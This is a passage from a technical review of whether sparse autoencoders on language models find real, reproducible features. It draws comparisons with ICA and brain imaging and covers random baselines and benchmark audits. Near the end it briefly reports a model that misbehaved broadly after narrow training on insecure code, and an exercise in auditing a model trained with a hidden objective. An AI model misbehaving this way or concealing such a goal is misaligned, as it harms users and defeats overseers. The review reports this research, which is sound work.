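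*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to the reference almost from the start, but the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's definition was only 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, the share rose from 28% to 47%. Low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the features have settled.

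Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, so most latents had a recognisable counterpart long before the directions agreed. Some of this agreement may come from shared initial weights. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. Agreement between runs that differ in both data and initial weights could be lower still.

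### A repair for unstable codes

All of these measures compare directions, but researchers who use an SAE to label or monitor text depend on its codes, meaning which latents are active on each input. Nelson and colleagues proved that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. They also paired the latents of two TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, each with 40 active latents per token. The average cosine between paired latents was 0.81, about the same as Song and colleagues had found. But the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either, which means the runs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents per token.

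Their identifiable SAE changes three things. It keeps the 40 coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so the dictionary no longer needs pairs of opposite atoms. A penalty pushes the dictionary towards an approximate form of the restricted isometry property. A five-round version of Gregor and LeCun's learned solver can replace the one-pass encoder.

The approximate condition requires every eigenvalue of the matrix of cosine similarities between the atoms active on either of two observed inputs to lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. For two atoms with a cosine of c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. The atoms (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.8, so their eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2 and δ is 0.8. The penalty is the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1, which for two atoms is c², here 0.64. During training, Nelson and colleagues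 apply the penalty to the 80 atoms that respond most strongly to each input, since these are the most likely to be confused with one another.

Their theorem on matching dictionaries and codes relies on this condition. The table shows how closely the runs agree as the changes accumulate. Agreement on codes is the share of active latents that two runs have in common.

| Design | Artificial data: dictionary | Artificial data: codes | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: codes | Pythia: error |
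|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative codes | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| And isometry penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| And five-round encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On artificial data with evenly spread atoms, the full design is almost perfectly reproducible. The comparison somewhat favors the full design, because half of the true coefficients are negative and an ordinary TopK autoencoder would need twice as many atoms to represent them.

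On Pythia, most of the benefit came from allowing negative codes. The isometry penalty had its intended effect on the dictionary, lowering the average squared distance from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the 0.10 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. When Nelson and colleagues computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, the codes agreed better between runs, but those from the SAE's own encoder agreed less well. The theorem also depends on the largest deviation, not the average. Even 80 random directions have eigenvalues from about 0.46 to 1.75, so δ is still large.

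The five-round encoder gave the lowest error and the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of training the encoder, not to its design. Choi and colleagues, who solve for each code separately instead of training an encoder, report the opposite effect on real activations. Across four vision and language settings, their dictionaries agreed 18% better between runs than the average of six SAE designs, and their codes 36% better. Better inference therefore seems to improve stability if the solver does not have to be learned.

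### Splitting and nested dictionaries

The number of latents in an SAE corresponds to the model order in ICA, and broad latents often split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that latents can also be split by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". They concluded that latents are not basic units of analysis.

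Some latents do not split in a larger SAE. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared two SAEs, one twice the size of the other, on a model trained on molecules. In the first layer, over 80% of the smaller SAE's features had a counterpart in the larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the deeper layers, the figure was 55–65%. Paulo and Belrose varied the number of latents and found that larger SAEs also agree less with each other.

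Matryoshka autoencoders answer the question of size by training several sizes together. Their loss adds up one reconstruction error per nested dictionary,

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ the next, and so on. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues trained, the nested dictionaries contained 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384 latents.

Training a Matryoshka autoencoder resembles analysing several model orders, but brain researchers fit each order separately, so they could discover that networks do not always nest and sometimes disappear. A Matryoshka autoencoder includes every latent of a smaller dictionary in the larger ones, so its nesting comes from the design and is not evidence that the model's features form a hierarchy.

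### A wrongly chosen L0

SAEs have a second setting, L0, which is the number of latents active per input and has no counterpart in standard ICA. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested it on artificial data in which 11 features were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

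The damage at low L0 has the same cause as hedging. When too few latents are active, an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 already did this. When two features were positively correlated, each one's latent included some of the other feature's direction. When they were negatively correlated, it included some of the opposite of that direction.

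Song and colleagues recommend choosing L0 by agreement between runs, because in their artificial data agreement was best near the true value and fell on either side. On real activations, however, both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement simply fell as L0 rose. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same decline, with 64% of latents stable at 64 active latents, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. A researcher who followed agreement alone would keep choosing smaller values, and when L0 is too small, the errors affect every latent. Either the true L0 of these activations is lower than the values in the experiments, or the rule from artificial data does not hold for real activations.

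### Agreement and truth

Runs can disagree even when the features they find are real. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between latents and true features, but 0.77 between runs. Because there were more latents than features, each run had several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs learned different ones. Disagreement still means that one SAE can't be treated as a complete list of a model's features, and it weakens any conclusion based on a single latent.

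Agreement between runs does not prove that features are real either. PCA gives the same components on every run, yet in the two-microphone example its first component is about 2.7s₁ + 3.1s₂, an almost equal mixture of the two voices. Absorption, hedging and a low L0 can also make the wrong features optimal, and every run may then find the same ones. Runs can also agree because they share a starting point. Google DeepMind used one random seed for all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, so Paulo and Belrose warn that similarities between the latents of adjacent layers may depend on that choice.

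Reproducibility is more useful for rejecting features than for confirming them. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but hardly any latents were stable.

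## Testing a decomposition when the true components are unknown

Neither agreement between runs nor a plausible appearance can confirm that a component is real. Engineers and brain researchers learned this when they found convincing components in data that had no such structure. They began to test their methods on problems with known answers, using either sources they had made themselves or data with nothing to find. Interpretability researchers now run both kinds of test on SAEs.

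### Spikes and bumps

ICA finds components by searching for heavy tails, and a single spike has the heaviest tails possible. A signal that is zero at all but one of 500 samples has an excess kurtosis of about 497, compared with 3 for a Laplace source. An algorithm that maximises kurtosis therefore returns a spike instead of a real source whenever it can build one. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warned that this happens when a recording has too few samples or too much noise.

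Even pure noise can yield a spike if it has enough dimensions. Suppose the whitened data are Gaussian noise with n dimensions and T samples. If the weights point in the direction of the data at one moment, the output at that moment is about √n, while the rest of the output stays roughly Gaussian. The excess kurtosis is then about

n²/T + 3(1 − n/T)² − 3

The effect appears in an early simulation that mixed three heavy-tailed sources, with 500 samples each, into 500 recordings with very little noise. Whitening scales every dimension it keeps to a variance of one, so it amplifies the noise in all but the first three. The table compares the formula with what ICA found.

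| Dimensions kept | Kurtosis of a spike made from noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 0 | all three sources |
| 50 | 4.4 | the sources, with more noise |
| 400 | 317 | spikes |

The same formula helps in judging ICA on language models. In Liu and Han's run on 1,000 activations with 768 dimensions, noise alone could have produced a kurtosis of almost 590, so convergence in most layers is little evidence that ICA found real structure. With a million activations, noise could produce a kurtosis of only about 0.6.

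Särelä and Vigário consider a second kind of artefact more serious. Brain signals are strongest at low frequencies, so neighbouring samples are similar and a recording contains less information than its length suggests. If the signal hardly changes within blocks of 10 samples, 500 samples contain only about as much information as 50 independent ones. ICA then produces smooth bumps, which look more like brain activity than spikes do. In the simulation, ICA failed to recover any of the three sources after smoothing over 10 samples and keeping 50 dimensions. Särelä and Vigário argue that the strict ICA model cannot solve this problem and that researchers have to model the data further.

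Reducing the number of dimensions helps with both artefacts. In *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis*, Sebek, Bortel and Sovka (2018) divided data from short brain recordings with many electrodes into several smaller subspaces and ran ICA on each. Wylie and colleagues instead screened the finished components, flagging any map with a very high peak, a largest cluster under 40 cubic centimetres and weights near zero everywhere else.

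Too few samples can also hide real structure. An equal mixture of R independent sources, each with kurtosis κ, has kurtosis κ/R, while the error in estimating kurtosis from T samples shrinks as 1/√T. *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* (Bi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the error hides the signal once R exceeds roughly κ√T. For Laplace sources and 10,000 samples, that limit is about 300 sources, ignoring constants.

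### The dead salmon

The best-known false discovery in brain imaging came from testing voxels one at a time, not from ICA. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They tested each of 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest, and 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

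About eight voxels should pass such a threshold by chance. They tend to appear in clusters because neighbouring voxels have similar noise and standard processing blurs them together. Bennett and colleagues then applied two corrections for multiple tests, one that limits the probability of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the results. No voxel passed either correction, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

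In a 2010 article with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported that 74% of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple tests, as had 60–75% in four other journals. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters had done so. Many of those that had not corrected relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size. The article cites a simulation in which pure noise almost always produced clusters that passed one such rule. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

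Searching an SAE for a latent that matches a concept also involves many tests. With 73,728 latents and a threshold of p < 0.001, about 74 would pass by chance. Checking the chosen latent on new texts removes most of these false matches, but a random direction can also carry real information about a concept. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. A latent along that direction would respond slightly to the feature in new texts too, so researchers need a random baseline as well as a correction for multiple tests.

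### Scoring against known sources

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true mixing matrix A and can multiply it by the estimated unmixing matrix W. If the separation is perfect, the product has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. The positions, signs and sizes of these entries do not matter, because they reflect only the order, signs and scales of the recovered sources.

A common error index, which Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, measures the distance from this pattern. For two sources, it divides the smaller entry of each row and column by the larger one, ignoring signs, and averages the four ratios. A product with rows (0, −3) and (2, 0) gets a perfect score of 0, while one with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) scores 0.1. Calhoun and colleagues used an error measure of this kind in their fMRI simulations.

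An overcomplete dictionary has no inverse, so SAE researchers compare the directions of the latents with those of the true features. The simplest score uses each true feature's cosine similarity with its nearest latent, but the same latent can count as the match for several features. *SynthSAEBench* therefore uses Song and colleagues' score, which averages the cosine similarity over one-to-one pairs of features and latents. Any such score needs to be compared with a chance level, because with 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, the nearest one to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34.

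### Autoencoders with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used those dimensions for a test with 3,200 random feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, where a match meant a cosine above 0.8.

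In the more realistic version, some features were active on one input in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly always the most common ones.

The gap between variance explained and features recovered is smaller than it looks. Feature frequencies vary so widely here that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features with very little loss in reconstruction. This doesn't explain the failures in the equal-frequency test, where TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions.

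*SynthSAEBench* makes the artificial data more like text. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features are arranged in trees, where a specific feature can be active only when the more general one above it is. The SAEs deliberately have fewer latents (4,096) than there are features, which encourages hedging. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting its matched features, while logistic regression probes trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Curved features cannot explain the gap, because the features are linear by construction.

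Autoencoders that use matching pursuit as their encoder explained the most variance on this benchmark but recovered features poorly. When the benchmark packed the same features into fewer dimensions, they explained more variance and recovered the features even less well. They had learned to use the overlap between features to improve reconstruction. Choi and colleagues' solver had recovered artificial dictionaries almost perfectly, but its dictionary had room for every feature.

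The best design differs between the two benchmarks. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. They used a different matching score and different training settings, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold for real models.

A language model with known components is a harder test, because nobody designs its features by hand. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. Each active neuron adds its own known direction to the layer's output. An SAE with the correct width and sparsity found directions with an average cosine of 0.47 to the true ones, compared with roughly 0.23 by chance. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. The transcoder has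 an advantage because its equations match the layer's, but the result suggests that a layer's outputs alone may be a poor guide to the units that produced them.

### Frozen weights

On real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose weights were partly random. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay random while the encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random while the encoder's thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees.

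The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active per token, on Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability is how accurately a language model can predict whether a latent is active from the latent's description. Probing uses the single best latent for each concept. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. Editing measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

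| Version | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, so no single random version matches the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen decoder in the table also draws its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so it reflects some information about the data. Across layers and models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, scored better on probing in 21 and scored better on editing in 20.

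The soft-frozen decoder can learn a rough version of many features, even though its directions start out random. The closest starting direction to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise that to 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues also tried requiring a cosine of at least 0.95 with the starting direction, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees and a cosine of about 0.40 with the feature. Variance explained fell to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing and editing scores evidently do not require accurate directions.

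Interpretability and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the stricter test here. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, so training the encoder clearly matters for interpretability. In probing, however, it achieved well over half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Editing is weak evidence about individual latents for a different reason. The test learns which latents to swap, and a combination of many inaccurate latents can still succeed.

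### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what can be learned about a language model from SAE interpretability scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the latents scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

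A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents that respond to single words and are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues confirmed that this consistency matters with a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. Scores fell to near chance.

They also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models. The SAEs had therefore found something different in the trained models, which the average description score did not reflect.

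Earlier comparisons had been more favourable. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found far more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Stability across seeds better separates trained from random models, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a random GPT-2.

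### The reliability of the benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench tests. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared some scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

Two tests failed, targeted perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Targeted perturbation checks whether deleting latents affects only the intended class. With 500 latents deleted, scores got worse as training continued. With 10 deleted, scores had no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on biased data, such as texts in which every doctor is a man, then deletes latents to remove the bias. A perfect artificial SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 50 or more latents,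 better SAEs tended to score lower.

These failures weaken some earlier results. Liu and Han's finding that ICA beat public SAEs at targeted perturbation now provides little evidence that ICA is better at this. Chanin and colleagues reported three gains for their weighted Matryoshka autoencoders, and one of them no longer counts. Their unexplained result that higher weights helped remove spurious correlations may have come from the test itself.

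Sparse probing did better. Its scores on artificial data generally rose with SAE quality, though with 16 latents per probe nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features. In the original version with one latent, the scores of two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder is smaller, although they averaged three runs. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 lowers this threshold to 0.004.

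Even this version could barely distinguish closely related designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each with three seeds. The variants differed by clearly more than the noise on only 7 of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Much of the literature on SAE designs relies on differences of this size.

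### Probes and unknown concepts

In a newer probing test, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined whether SAE latents make better probe inputs than raw activations. They included conditions that should favour latents, such as few examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data, but logistic regression on the activations did better overall. In AxBench, SAEs were also less effective for steering than either prompting or the difference of means. In work led by Lewis Smith, Google DeepMind's team found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than SAE-based ones, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

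An SAE starts at a disadvantage in such tests. It computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain more information than the activation, and the reconstruction error shows that they usually contain less. They can help a probe only by presenting the information in a form that is easier to learn from few examples. The probe also has labels, which play the role of the reference signal in adaptive filtering. The SAE has to separate features without labels, as in blind source separation, which engineers do not normally use when they have a clean reference.

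In a 2025 position paper, Kenny Peng and colleagues concluded that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The most persuasive successes have been discoveries. Also in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied why training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. They looked for SAE latents that had become more active after the training and found one associated with morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made the retrained model behave better. They could not have started with an ordinary probe, because nobody had labelled this concept in advance.

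In an exercise at Anthropic the same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, with methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Their success is weaker evidence for SAEs, because the teams also had other tools.

Successes like these are compatible with poor benchmark scores. If trained and random latents get the same score, the score is not evidence for or against the trained ones being real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues describe their own results as "not a verdict against SAEs". The random baselines remove the support that high scores once seemed to give, so evidence that a particular latent is real has to come from experiments on that latent.

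Steering is such an experiment, but it doesn't establish what the latent does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song immediately, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect is partly due to the disturbance of other regions. The paper recommends stating what a component is supposed to compute and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. For the latent in GPT-4o, a useful comparison would be a frozen-decoder SAE, whose directions are random. If the same search through those directions found an equally effective one, the steering result would provide little evidence about the learned dictionary.
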